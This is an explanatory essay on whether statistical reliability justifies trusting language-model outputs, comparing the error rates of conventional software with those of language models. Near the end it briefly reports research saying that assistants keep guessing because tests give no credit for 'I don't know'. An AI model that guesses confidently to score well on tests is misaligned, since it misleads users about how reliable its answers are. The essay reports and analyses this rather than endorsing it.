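# Should statistical reliability justify trusting AI outputs? The error rates of conventional software and language models compared

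## The argument that a low error rate is enough

Statistical reliability means a high proportion of correct outputs. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether it is enough to justify believing a source, and the question now applies to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People trust conventional software, in which programmers write the instructions, even though it contains mistakes. Some conclude that a language model deserves the same trust if it is wrong no more often.

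Suppose a bookkeeper keeps a small firm's accounts in a spreadsheet. At the end of March she copies the expenses total into her report without adding up the column herself. She then gives the same accounts to a language model and asks for a one-page summary for the owner, covering which costs rose, which customers are late in paying, and how much cash is left. The summary reads well. Checking it against the ledger would take most of an hour, and she wonders whether she needs to, since she didn't check the total and knows that spreadsheets are sometimes wrong too.

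Her reasoning, if she decides to skip the check, goes roughly like this:

1. People justifiably trust conventional software, although it sometimes errs.
2. What justifies this trust is that the software errs rarely.
3. Some language models err as rarely on some tasks.
4. So the outputs of those models, on those tasks, deserve the same trust.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that a low error rate justifies trust. If that is a general rule, covering anything that errs as rarely, then the conclusion follows from the rule and the claim about language models, without the opening premise about software. That premise still provides evidence for the rule. Hardly anyone wants to call the bookkeeper careless for trusting her spreadsheet. If she isn't careless, something makes her trust reasonable, and a low error rate is the obvious candidate.

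### Who has argued this, and who has rejected it

The philosopher Sam Baron gave a plain version of this argument in a radio interview, ABC's *AI, reliability and trust* (2025). In one of his examples, researchers can test a medical diagnosis system by comparing its diagnoses with the diseases that patients turn out to have. They can repeat the comparison for patients in America, Australia and Europe without looking inside the system. Baron also imagines someone finding an alien device in a field that keeps recommending recipes to suit the finder's tastes. Nobody can explain the device, even in principle, but he thinks it is perfectly fine to rely on it once it has done well for long enough. He says people already stop questioning most of the technology they use without knowing how it works, and as far as that attitude goes, "There doesn't seem to be anything particularly different about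 the AI case".

Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, defends the underlying claim that the kinds of trust suited to AI do not require anyone to explain how it works. Ning Fan replied that opacity disqualifies these systems as objects of trust, and Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, sided with Baron. In the interview, however, Baron claims less than the bookkeeper does. He supplies the rule and the parallel with other technology, but does not argue that any particular language model has the required track record. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, gives the most exact version of the rule, called computational reliabilism. It holds that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it, and Durán wants more evidence of reliability than a raw accuracy figure.

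Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots* (2025), accepts that a low error rate can justify trusting conventional software, but not chatbots. When an online shop lists a product as out of stock, he believes it without confirmation, though he knows the page could be wrong. He thinks it makes no sense to report a single ratio of true to false outputs for chatbots, because the ratio differs between products, changes whenever a company retrains or adjusts its model, and depends on the topic and the wording of the question. Magnus drew his own examples from ChatGPT 3.5, a 2023 model, so those errors are poor evidence about current models, but his objection to a single ratio doesn't depend on them.

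*In Large Language Models We Trust?*, published in Communications of the ACM, objects to this argument on engineering grounds. Engineers trust a machine within a "safe operating range" that they have carefully determined. Chipmakers, for instance, measure how errors increase as a chip's clock runs faster, and warn customers against running it too fast. According to the article, researchers have not managed to define such a range for language models. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, grants that these systems are usually right but denies that this makes them worthy of trust.

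### Errors, rates and trust

Several words in this dispute have looser everyday meanings, so a disagreement about facts can look like one about principle, or the reverse.

An *error* is a wrong output, whatever its cause. (Engineers often call this a failure.) A *fault* is a defect in a program that produces errors on certain inputs. Suppose the bookkeeper's formula adds up rows 2 to 40. The total is right in a month with 39 entries, but in a month with 42 the formula leaves out the last three and the total is wrong. The fault is in the spreadsheet all year, but it produces errors only in months with more than 39 entries.

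An *error rate* is the share of outputs that are wrong, over a stated set of inputs and in a stated unit, such as the answer, the task or the hour of operation. A model can have several error rates on the same project, depending on the unit and the kind of statement. *Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) examined what Anthropic's model Claude told its user during the writing of a 21,000-line program. Statements that reported or verified a fact were accurate 94.3% of the time, yet roughly one response in every four or five contained at least one inaccuracy. Both figures can hold because a response usually contains several statements. If a response contained four, each with an independent 94.3% chance of being right, all four would be right with probability 0.943⁴, or about 0.79, and about one response in five would contain an error. Accuracy also depended on the kind of statement, and fell to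 79.4% when Claude proposed a fix to the program's design.

A *deterministic* system gives the same output whenever the input and its internal state are the same. The sum formula is deterministic even when it is faulty, since it gives the same wrong total for the same 42 entries every time. A *stochastic* system can, by chance, give different outputs for the same input. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) gives the example of asking a language model to "add error handling to this function". One run might add input checks and another might add logging, whereas a compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, would translate the code faithfully.

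In practice, the contrast between conventional software and language models is less sharp. Haldar, in *But LLMs are not deterministic!*, lists unpredictable parts of ordinary computing, such as the order in which parallel threads run and when a program clears unused memory, and he argues that engineers have always built dependable systems out of such parts. Some of his examples are changes of internal state, not chance in the strict sense. He also proposes surrounding the model with specifications, tests and human review, so he is defending the whole system rather than unchecked outputs.

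*Reliance* is acting as if an output is right, and *trust* is reliance without checking that output independently. The bookkeeper relies on the expenses total when she puts it in the report, but she trusts it only if she hasn't added up the column some other way. *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (Ferrario and Loi, 2022) uses a similar account, called "trust as anti-monitoring". *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* treats such trust as a matter of degree that depends on how much effort a user puts into monitoring, so a bookkeeper who spot-checks two figures out of twenty would still trust the summary to some extent.

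Many philosophers think trust requires more than a low error rate. Pritchard describes a slapdash tax adviser whose boss regularly audits his work. A client can rely on this adviser without trusting him. Being let down by a trusted person is a betrayal, whereas a car that won't start is a disappointment. Koskinen reserves the relevant kind of trust for agents who can take responsibility for their actions, so on this view people can only rely on AI. The bookkeeper's argument doesn't depend on the distinction between trust and reliance, because she can decide whether to check her spreadsheet's results without believing that it has good intentions.

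*Verification* is checking an output or a program against a specification, a statement of what counts as a correct output for each input. The specification for the expenses total is short (the sum of every entry in the column), and she can verify the figure with a calculator. A specification for "a summary of the accounts" is much harder to write, because someone has to decide which cost increases are worth mentioning.

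*Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right at that confidence. If a model marks a hundred figures "90% sure" and ninety are right, it is well calibrated at that level. If only seventy are right, it is overconfident, and a user who trusted the percentage would skip checks she should make.

### How a language model produces text

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word, a few digits or a punctuation mark. Training has adjusted a very large set of numbers inside the model until it predicts well how text continues. Given the accounts and the bookkeeper's request, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After the words "The largest increase was in", the token for "rent" might get 0.6 and the token for "fuel" 0.3, with the remainder spread over all the others. A selection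 step then picks one, which can involve chance. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely token. At zero it always picks the most likely one, although Trail of Bits points out that an update to the model can still change the result. The program adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation on the longer text, until it picks a token that marks the end. The ledger influences the probabilities because it is part of the text that the model is continuing, and "rent" may well be the most likely token because rent did rise most. But no step in the loop compares the finished sentence with the ledger. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts tools for inspecting a model's internals to non-expert audiences, includes a quiz question on the fact that a model produces true and false statements in the same way, by predicting likely text. Developers can connect a model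 to a calculator or a search engine, whose results are then added to the text. Fowler, in *Some thoughts on LLMs and Software Development*, advises against asking a model for any answer that a deterministic calculation can give, though he allows asking it to write the code for the calculation. The bookkeeper has followed that advice so far, since her total comes from a formula and only the summary comes from the model.

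### What each premise needs

The premise about conventional software is true only if people trust the software in the sense above and are reasonable to do so, and neither condition is guaranteed. If the bookkeeper reconciles her books with the bank statement every quarter, she does check her totals, but late. Conventional software also ranges from a spreadsheet program's addition function, which millions of people use every day, to a macro that a colleague wrote last Tuesday. The premise is plausible for the addition function, but few people would extend it to the macro without testing the macro first.

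The claim that rare errors justify this trust requires rarity to be sufficient by itself, but in conventional software it is accompanied by several other features. *Why your boss isn't worried about AI*, an essay for readers outside computing, lists beliefs that hold for regular software but, it argues, mislead people about AI: mistakes in the code cause the bugs, careful reading can find them, a fixed bug stays fixed, and the same input gives the same behaviour. The essay concedes that an identical prompt can technically produce an identical response, but adds that a stray question mark may be enough to change it. If the bookkeeper's trust in her spreadsheet depends partly on features like these, a model could match the spreadsheet's error rate and still lack part of what made the spreadsheet trustworthy. A defender can reply that the features matter only because they keep errors rare, and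 that they add nothing once the rate is known. Measurement alone won't settle this disagreement, which is probably the deepest in the whole argument.

The premise about language models covers only "some models" and "some tasks". It helps the bookkeeper only if it holds for her model and her task, on accounts like hers. The error rates must also be measured per the same unit. A spreadsheet total is one number, while a summary may contain twenty. If each figure in the summary is wrong once in a thousand times, independently of the rest, about one summary in fifty contains a wrong figure. A model could therefore match the spreadsheet's error rate per figure and still produce a summary with an error about twenty times as often as the spreadsheet produces a wrong total.

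The argument also assumes that equal error rates justify equal trust, whatever the errors are like. An invented late-paying customer and a total that leaves out three entries each count as one error, but the firm's owner might not consider them equally serious.

### Three questions inside one

"Is the model reliable enough to trust?" runs together questions that need different kinds of evidence:

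- Is the error rate low?
- Can anyone know that it is low?
- Would knowing it justify trust in a single output?

A model's error rate on the accounts it receives may be low even if no one has counted the errors, but knowing that it is low takes evidence. The bookkeeper may have read a dozen earlier summaries and found nothing wrong, but a model that errs on one summary in fifty would get through a dozen in a row nearly four times out of five. Baron is right that testers can measure accuracy from outputs alone, but they still have to measure it, and on the right kind of case. *Of Opaque Oracles*, which defends scientists' use of the protein-structure program AlphaFold2, explicitly requires that empirical work has compellingly established the system's reliability for a given context. Magnus's doubts also apply here, since a figure established for last spring's version of a chatbot may not hold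 for this one.

Suppose the bookkeeper knows that her model errs on one summary in a thousand for firms like hers. She is looking at the summary for March, which included a refund that someone posted twice, and that may be just the sort of entry the model gets wrong. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) argues that average accuracy is necessary but insufficient, because a source can be reliable overall and give no sign that it is unreliable in a specific case. One can answer that if she can't tell the odd months from the ordinary ones, the average is the best evidence she has about this summary, and that she treats her spreadsheet the same way. More test results could persuade someone who doubts that the error rate is low, but they wouldn't answer Pritchard's objection, which already accepts that it is.

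## How conventional software fails

The bookkeeper's faulty formula gives a wrong total only when a month has more than 39 entries, and chance plays no part in how it works. If two months a year are that busy, she gets a wrong total one month in six. In January she can't predict which months those will be, because the number of entries depends on orders from the firm's customers and invoices from its suppliers.

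Butler and Finelli (1993) point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that software doesn't wear out and that a fault is present throughout a program's life. To that extent, they write, "software reliability is meaningless", because a program is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification. But a program's inputs arrive unpredictably from its surroundings, so errors occur as if at random. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) likewise argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a program's reliability means its reliability in a particular environment, and that it varies considerably from one user to another.

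### The error rate of a deterministic program

A program's *operational profile* is a list of the inputs it receives in use, together with how often each one occurs. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, treat the inputs as random draws from this profile. Write Q(x) for the share of actual inputs that are x, and e(x) for the chance that the program errs when given x. Then, summing over all inputs x,

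error rate = Σ Q(x) · e(x)

For a deterministic program, e(x) is always 0 or 1, provided that x includes any internal state that affects the output, such as a balance carried over from last month. The error rate is therefore the combined share, under Q, of the inputs on which the program is wrong. It can change when a programmer rewrites the program, which alters e, or when a user uses the same program for something else, which alters Q.

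Testers need statistics because they can't list all the inputs on which e(x) is 1, except for trivial programs. Musa and Ackerman explain that the possible inputs vastly outnumber the tests anyone could run, and that an input that works may differ from one that doesn't by a single bit out of thousands. Testers also can't safely infer how a program will handle untested inputs from the tests it has passed. An engineer who has seen a bridge carry twenty tonnes can infer that it will carry ten, but a program that is right for 10 and for 12 may be wrong for 11.

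### One fault, very different error rates

Microsoft's *Excel incorrectly assumes that the year 1900 is a leap year* describes a fault that the company has deliberately left in its spreadsheet program. An older program, Lotus 1-2-3, treated 1900 as a leap year, and Microsoft copied the mistake in Excel so that users could move worksheets between the two programs. As a result, Excel gives the wrong day of the week for dates in January and February 1900, the first two months of its calendar. Correcting the fault would shift almost every date in existing worksheets by a day.

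Suppose the bookkeeper runs this function on 10,000 dates, and exactly one of them, the day a client bought its premises, falls in February 1900. A historian runs the same function on the dates of 10,000 letters written between 1900 and 1903, of which 500 fall in the two affected months. Their error rates are:

- Bookkeeper: 0.0001 × 1 + 0.9999 × 0 = 0.0001, or 0.01%
- Historian: 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.05, or 5%

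The historian's error rate is 500 times the bookkeeper's, although both use the same program with the same fault. The function always gives the wrong answer for 10 February 1900 and the right one for 10 February 2020, so neither rate is the chance of an error on a particular date. The 0.01% rate applies to the bookkeeper only while she doesn't know which dates the fault affects. Once she has read Microsoft's page, she can look up the one bad date in an old calendar and rely on the function for the other 9,999.

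Whether errors occur "as if at random" also depends on how the inputs are chosen. If every input has the same chance p of producing an error, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error in n inputs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the formula that Butler and Finelli use. A thousand dates drawn at random from the bookkeeper's profile would have a probability of about 0.1 of including at least one that produces an error. But the historian probably works through the letters in order. In that case the first 500 weekdays are all wrong and the remaining 9,500 are all right, rather than each having a 5% chance of being wrong.

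In 1994, Intel and IBM publicly disagreed about how often Intel's Pentium processor would produce errors, because this rate, too, depended on how the chip was used. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) explains that the chip divided certain pairs of numbers incorrectly because a lookup table in its circuitry lacked some entries. Although the fault was in hardware, it was part of the design, as a software fault is. Intel said that an average spreadsheet user would meet an error about once in 27,000 years, while IBM Research (1994) said once in 24 days.

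| | Intel's assumptions | IBM's assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error per division | 1 in 9 billion | 1 in 100 million |
| Divisions per user per day | 1,000 | 4.2 million |
| Average time between errors | about 27,000 years | about 24 days |

Intel had assumed that every pattern of digits was equally likely. IBM simulated calculations in dollars and cents, which are far more likely to produce the patterns that can trigger the fault. For example, when a computer subtracts 1.1 from 4.1, it stores a number slightly different from 3, and dividing by that number could trigger the fault. IBM's estimate of the error rate per division was therefore 90 times as high as Intel's. The rest of the gap between the companies' estimates, a factor of 4,200, came from different assumptions about how often a spreadsheet user divides.

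IBM was a competitor in chips, and its estimate rested on rough round numbers. But Vaughan Pratt, a Stanford computer scientist, also found a wide spread in his own study. Stanford News Service's *Error rate of Pentium bug varies widely with application* reports that his estimates ranged from one error in 40 billion divisions, for perfectly random numbers, to one in a few thousand for the most vulnerable applications. Intel eventually agreed to replace the chips, at a cost of $475 million. The bookkeeper's argument begins from the fact that software rarely errs, but it doesn't specify for which users that is true.

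### Why debugging gets slower

For users, the size of a fault is the total share of inputs on which it causes errors, which has little to do with how many lines of code are wrong. Suppose a program has one fault that affects one input in a hundred and another that affects one in a million. If testers run 500 tests drawn from the operational profile, they have a 99.3% chance of encountering the first fault and a 0.05% chance of encountering the second. Fixing the first improves the program a great deal. The second will probably take much longer to find, and fixing it will improve the program only slightly.

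Littlewood and Strigini illustrate this with records from the testing of a command and control system, whose programmers fixed faults as errors revealed them. After every tenth error, they estimated the mean time to failure, which is the average running time before the next error. Some of their figures, in units of running time, are:

| Errors so far | Total time on test | Estimated mean time to failure |
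|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 |

Between the 40th error and the 130th, the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold, while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge that these figures come from one program and one statistical model, but they report seeing the same pattern consistently in their work.

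In a smaller program that Butler and Finelli discuss, the faults that caused the most errors were removed first. With one fault removed, the program still erred on 98% of inputs. Removing a second fault reduced the error rate to 10.7%, and removing a third reduced it to 0.26%. Removing the next three reduced it only to 0.077%. As the error rate falls, a tester needs more inputs to see another error, on average about 380 at 0.26% and about 1,300 at 0.077%.

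The best-known evidence on how often individual software faults cause failures comes from Ed Adams, who in 1984 published an analysis of failure reports for nine of IBM's most widely used software products. About a third of the faults caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of execution. *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990) reprints his figures, which put that proportion between 31% and 34% for each of the nine products. Adams divided the faults into eight classes by how often they caused failures. The two rarest classes made up 61.6% of the faults that IBM fixed but only 2.9% of the errors that a typical user would see, while the two most frequent made up 1.4% of the fixes and 53.7% of the errors.

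Adams's data are old, and there are few others to compare them with. Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, calls the data set tiny, but one of the few public ones that record how much customers used the software. IBM had this information because it charged for machine usage. I would not apply the exact percentages to software such as a modern phone app, but the explanation for the general pattern isn't specific to IBM, since use exposes large faults sooner than small ones.

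A program can contain many faults yet rarely go wrong for any one user. If each of a hundred faults causes an error about once in 5,000 years of running, together they cause about one error every fifty years on a single machine. A million machines running continuously would have about 20,000 errors a year, so the maker hears about errors that most customers never see.

Fixing small faults also carries a risk, so it can be sensible to leave alone a fault that causes a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Cobb and Mills report that Adams traced most of the failures to earlier attempts to fix something else. Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program, and that most statistical models of debugging assume the fixes work.

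Cobb and Mills conclude that testers should choose inputs in proportion to how often users would supply them, instead of trying to exercise every path through the code. By their calculation, this improves the mean time to failure about 21 times as efficiently. They were promoting a development method built on such testing. Their measure also counts every error equally, although a fault that almost never matters can still destroy something expensive when it does. Finally, this kind of testing depends on a correct description of the expected use.

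### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to software in the inertial reference system, the unit that measures a rocket's orientation and movement. Engineers had carried the software over almost unchanged from an earlier rocket, Ariane 4, where it had worked.

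One part of this software aligned the unit's sensors before launch. On Ariane 4, it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off because of a feature that let crews restart an interrupted countdown quickly, which they had used once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need the feature, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

During the flight, this part calculated a value related to horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value grew too large to convert. The unit shut down, as its specification required after any such exception. The backup unit ran identical software and had shut down a moment earlier for the same reason. The main computer treated the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swivelled the engine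 nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

Engineers had identified seven variables whose conversion might fail and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the load on the computer, because they believed that physical limits or a wide safety margin kept the values small enough. This held on Ariane 4, because its path in the first 40 seconds kept the horizontal value below the limit. In the formula, e(x) was always 1 for large values, but Q(x) was zero for all of them on Ariane 4, so a hundred more successful Ariane 4 flights would not have revealed the fault.

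Ground testing could have revealed the fault. Reviews and tests had led to thousands of corrections, according to ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996), but nobody had run the unit on Ariane 5's trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's specification. When investigators later simulated the real flight path, the software failed in the same way. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board also noted that a written statement of the unit's operating limits would have exposed the mismatch. Such a statement was possible because the limit was an exact number in the code.

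The accident is hard to fit into Butler and Finelli's division of programs into correct and incorrect. The unit's written specification didn't mention the new trajectory, and it required the shutdown that led to the loss of the rocket. The Board blamed errors in both the specification and the design. It also criticised the habit of assuming software is correct until proven faulty, and recommended assuming it is faulty until shown to be correct.

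The bookkeeper's formula could likewise work perfectly for years, until the firm grows. Conditions can also change just because time passes. In the discussion to which Jones contributed, the safety researcher Peter Ladkin asks what anyone can learn from tests run before the year 2000 about how a system will behave after it. He answers that the tests should include both conditions, which works for changes that someone has foreseen.

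Engineers still disagree about whether to attach probabilities to design faults. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, report that some practitioners they respect firmly oppose this and think the resulting numbers encourage self-delusion. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone puts a number on it. Their reply seems right, as long as the number covers uncertainty about both which inputs will arrive and which ones the program gets wrong. The Ariane engineers, for example, could have predicted the rocket's path quite well but were mistaken about what their software would do on it.

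### When the same input gives different outputs

So far e(x) has been 0 or 1, but on a real computer it can fall in between, because radiation can flip a bit in memory and make a program with no fault in its logic work on wrong data. Airbus (2025) announced in November that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls of its A320 family, and asked airlines to install software or hardware protection on a significant number of aircraft. According to a working paper published by ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, the vulnerable part is the computer that controls the elevators and ailerons.

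Rounding can also make results vary, although each rounding step is deterministic. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A program that splits a long sum between several processors may combine the parts in whatever order they finish, and so get a different last digit on different runs. This is usually harmless, but it matters if the program then tests whether two totals are exactly equal.

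A timing fault disrupted Amazon's cloud computing business in October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes a *race condition*, a fault that produces errors only when separate processes act in a certain order. Several copies of a program were updating the internet address records for DynamoDB, a database service. Each copy checked that its plan for the records was newer than the last one applied before starting to apply it. One copy ran into unusual delays, and by the time it wrote its plan, another had installed a newer one. The old plan overwrote the new one, and a clean-up process then deleted the old plan because it was out of date. That left the service with no addresses, and engineers had to repair the records by hand.

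If x includes the exact timing of every process, e(x) is again 0 or 1, but customers don't choose that timing, and testers can't easily reproduce it. For an ordinary request, e(x) is better treated as a probability between 0 and 1, and the formula for the error rate still works. AWS treated the variation as a defect to remove. It switched off the automation worldwide and promised to fix the race condition before turning it back on.

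## How language model errors differ from software faults

AWS treated varying behaviour as a defect, but the developers of language models introduce it on purpose. The formula for a program's error rate, Σ Q(x) · e(x), also works for a language model. The chance of an error on input x, e(x), was always 0 or 1 for the bookkeeper's spreadsheet, but it can be anything from 0 to 1 for a language model. She could send the same accounts to the model twice and get one correct summary and another that names the wrong late-paying customer.

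### Sampling and temperature

Randomness arises when the program selects the next token. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that the program usually makes this selection with a pseudo-random number generator. The generator is a deterministic program that turns a starting number, the seed, into a sequence of numbers that look random. Fixing the seed therefore makes a run repeatable if the model, text, selection settings and arithmetic also stay the same. Users of commercial chatbots rarely control all of these, so the output they see varies by chance.

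Temperature works by rescaling the raw scores from which the model computes its probabilities. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, then

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose that after "The largest increase was in" only three tokens have any real chance, and that at temperature 1 their probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Other temperatures change them as follows:

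| Temperature | "rent" | "fuel" | "wages" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 0 (always the highest score) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If rent rose most, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduces the chance of an error at this step from 0.4 to 0. But if fuel rose most, the same change raises it from 0.7 to 1. A low temperature makes the output more repeatable, but makes it more accurate only where the most likely token is correct.

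One different token can change everything after it, because the model continues from the text it has already produced. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-support program built on a language model. Given the same message, the program may ask the customer a question in one run, look up the account in another, and recommend passing the case to a person in a third. Users cannot always reduce this randomness by lowering the model's temperature setting. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request that sets the temperature on Claude Haiku 5.5, a model launched in October, can return an error.

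### Why temperature zero still gives varying answers

A language model can give different answers to the same request even at temperature zero, which removes the random draw. In a test described in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), researchers gave the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included the physicist's date of birth. They first differed on his birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", both of which are true.

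The operations that run a language model rarely depend on which parallel calculation finishes first, and multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor gave exactly the same result each time. Thinking Machines therefore found that graphics processors adding up partial results in whatever order they finish, a common explanation for why a model's output can vary for the same input, is not the main cause.

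The variation comes mostly from servers processing requests from many users together, in batches, to save time. The software chooses the fastest way to split up its sums for each batch size, so a different batch size can change the order of addition and slightly alter the last digit of the result. This usually has no visible effect, but when two tokens have almost equal scores, it can change which one scores higher. The answer a user gets may therefore depend on how busy the server was.

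This is deterministic from the server's side, so e(x) is still 0 or 1 if x includes every request in the batch. But users don't see the other requests, just as AWS customers didn't see the timing of the processes that updated AWS's address records.

Thinking Machines rewrote the routines so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The new routines are slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

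Later work has mostly tried to reduce the slowdown. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that vLLM and SGLang, two programs for running models on servers, adopted this approach, but that a single user who asks for repeatable output can cut the speed of a whole batch by 56%. It proposes running the fast version, checking its results, and redoing those that don't match. *CoRun* (2026) instead keeps the shape of each batch fixed, and produced 15% to 324% more text in the same time than the original fix. *Vosti* (2026) points out that repeatable arithmetic isn't enough, because the parts of the server that schedule requests and store earlier text also affect its inputs. *LLM-42* also reports that, as of January, operators used repeatable output mainly for debugging and verification. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), published in November, reports that no equivalent fix was known to have been evaluated for models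 that generate images.

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact repeatability "a *tractable engineering problem*", and the evidence supports this for text. Someone who distrusts language models only because they can answer the same question differently each time should be willing to trust a slower model that always gives the same answer.

### Errors that remain without chance

A deterministic language model would still make an error wherever its most probable answer was wrong. *When Stability Fails* (2026) tested three language models on selecting genes that met a statistical threshold. Repeated requests typically produced identical lists, yet some of those lists shared no genes with the list from DESeq2, an established statistical program.

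Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that some errors follow from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which developers fit a model to a very large body of text. Further training turns the resulting *base model* into an assistant. The proof links the base model's rate of false statements to the simpler task of telling valid outputs from invalid ones.

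Divide all plausible outputs into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Now imagine a test in which half the items come from the training text, which contains only valid statements, and half are random members of E. The base model can serve as the judge. It accepts an item if its probability of producing that item is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If c is the share of items that this judge misclassifies, then

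base model's error rate ≥ 2c − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between how often the model's outputs pass the threshold and how often training text does.

The judge can make two kinds of error, and each adds to the error rate. If it accepts a false statement, the model must have given that statement a probability above 1/|E| and will produce it that often. If it rejects a true statement, the model has given too little probability to a statement that occurs in the training text. In a calibrated model, outputs below the threshold have about the same total probability as they have in the training text. True statements can account for only a little of that total, because there are few of them and each is below the threshold, so most of the total must come from false statements.

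A question about a person's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio of valid answers to errors, |V|/|E|, is about 0.005. If the judge misclassifies 10% of the items, a well-calibrated base model makes false statements at least 19% of the time.

A stranger's birthday also follows no pattern a model could learn. For arbitrary facts like this, Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate should be at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in training. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least 20% of all birthday facts wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next item would be new. When many facts appear only once in training, many others are probably missing, and the model can only guess at those.

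The exact theorem subtracts corrections, the largest of which is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples. This correction is about 12 percentage points for a million examples, which would reduce the 20% lower bound to about 8%, and 1.5 points for a hundred million, which would reduce it to about 18%. Kalai and colleagues also give a calibrated method whose error rate is close to the share of facts seen once, so nobody could raise the lower bound by much.

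The result depends on several assumptions:

- The training text contains no false statements. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when it does.
- Questions come up as often in use as they do in the training text.
- For the part about facts seen once, each question has a single right answer, independent of all the others, with one way to write it.
- The bound is only useful if δ is small. Kalai and colleagues argue that it usually is after pretraining, because otherwise simply rescaling the model's probabilities would fit the text better.

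Whether an output counts as a hallucination can also depend on how a fact is defined. *Innovation* (2026) notes that in an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, a statement was a fact only if it belonged to the source of the documents. A model trained on Wikipedia would then "hallucinate" whenever it produced a true statement that isn't in Wikipedia.

The theorem's bound applies to base models, and Kalai and colleagues explicitly reject the conclusion, sometimes drawn from it, that language models will always make things up. A program that answered only what it could from a database and a calculator, and otherwise said "I don't know", would make no errors. It would escape the bound because it would be badly calibrated in the sense of δ, and assistants are often less well calibrated than base models. Kalai and colleagues think assistants keep guessing largely because most tests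 give no credit for "I don't know", and they propose scoring the tests differently.

The part about facts seen once also has little to do with the bookkeeper, because her figures are in the ledger she gave the model. Errors about material in the prompt have other causes. In 2025, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in DEEPSEEK. It received the word as four tokens, D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes its reasoning before answering, spelled out the word and counted one D.

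The operational profile matters as much for questions about remembered facts as it did for Excel's dates. Large models seldom err on Einstein's birthday, which appears in many documents. A user who asks about famous physicists could measure a very different error rate from one who asks the same model about local councillors.

### Two systems with the same error rate

Suppose two systems each fail on 1% of requests. The first always fails on the same inputs and is right on all the others. The second fails 1% of the time on every input.

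A user runs each request three times and takes the answer that at least two runs agree on. With Fixed this achieves nothing, since all three runs give the same wrong answer on the bad inputs. With Scattered, the majority is wrong only if at least two runs err, which has probability

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298

or about 0.03%. This calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that two wrong runs agree with each other, as they must on a yes-or-no question. If there are many ways to be wrong, two wrong runs will often disagree, and the user will at least see that there is no majority.

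| | Fixed | Scattered |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, one run | 1% | 1% |
| Error rate, majority of three runs | 1% | 0.03% |
| Chance of at least one error in 100 runs of one randomly chosen input | 1% | 63% |

Fixed is better for some purposes. Someone who makes the same request every day will never see an error from Fixed if that request is outside the bad 1%, but will probably see one from Scattered within a hundred days. Once testers find Fixed's bad inputs, they can also warn people about them, as Microsoft does for dates in early 1900. They can't do this for Scattered, because its errors aren't tied to particular inputs.

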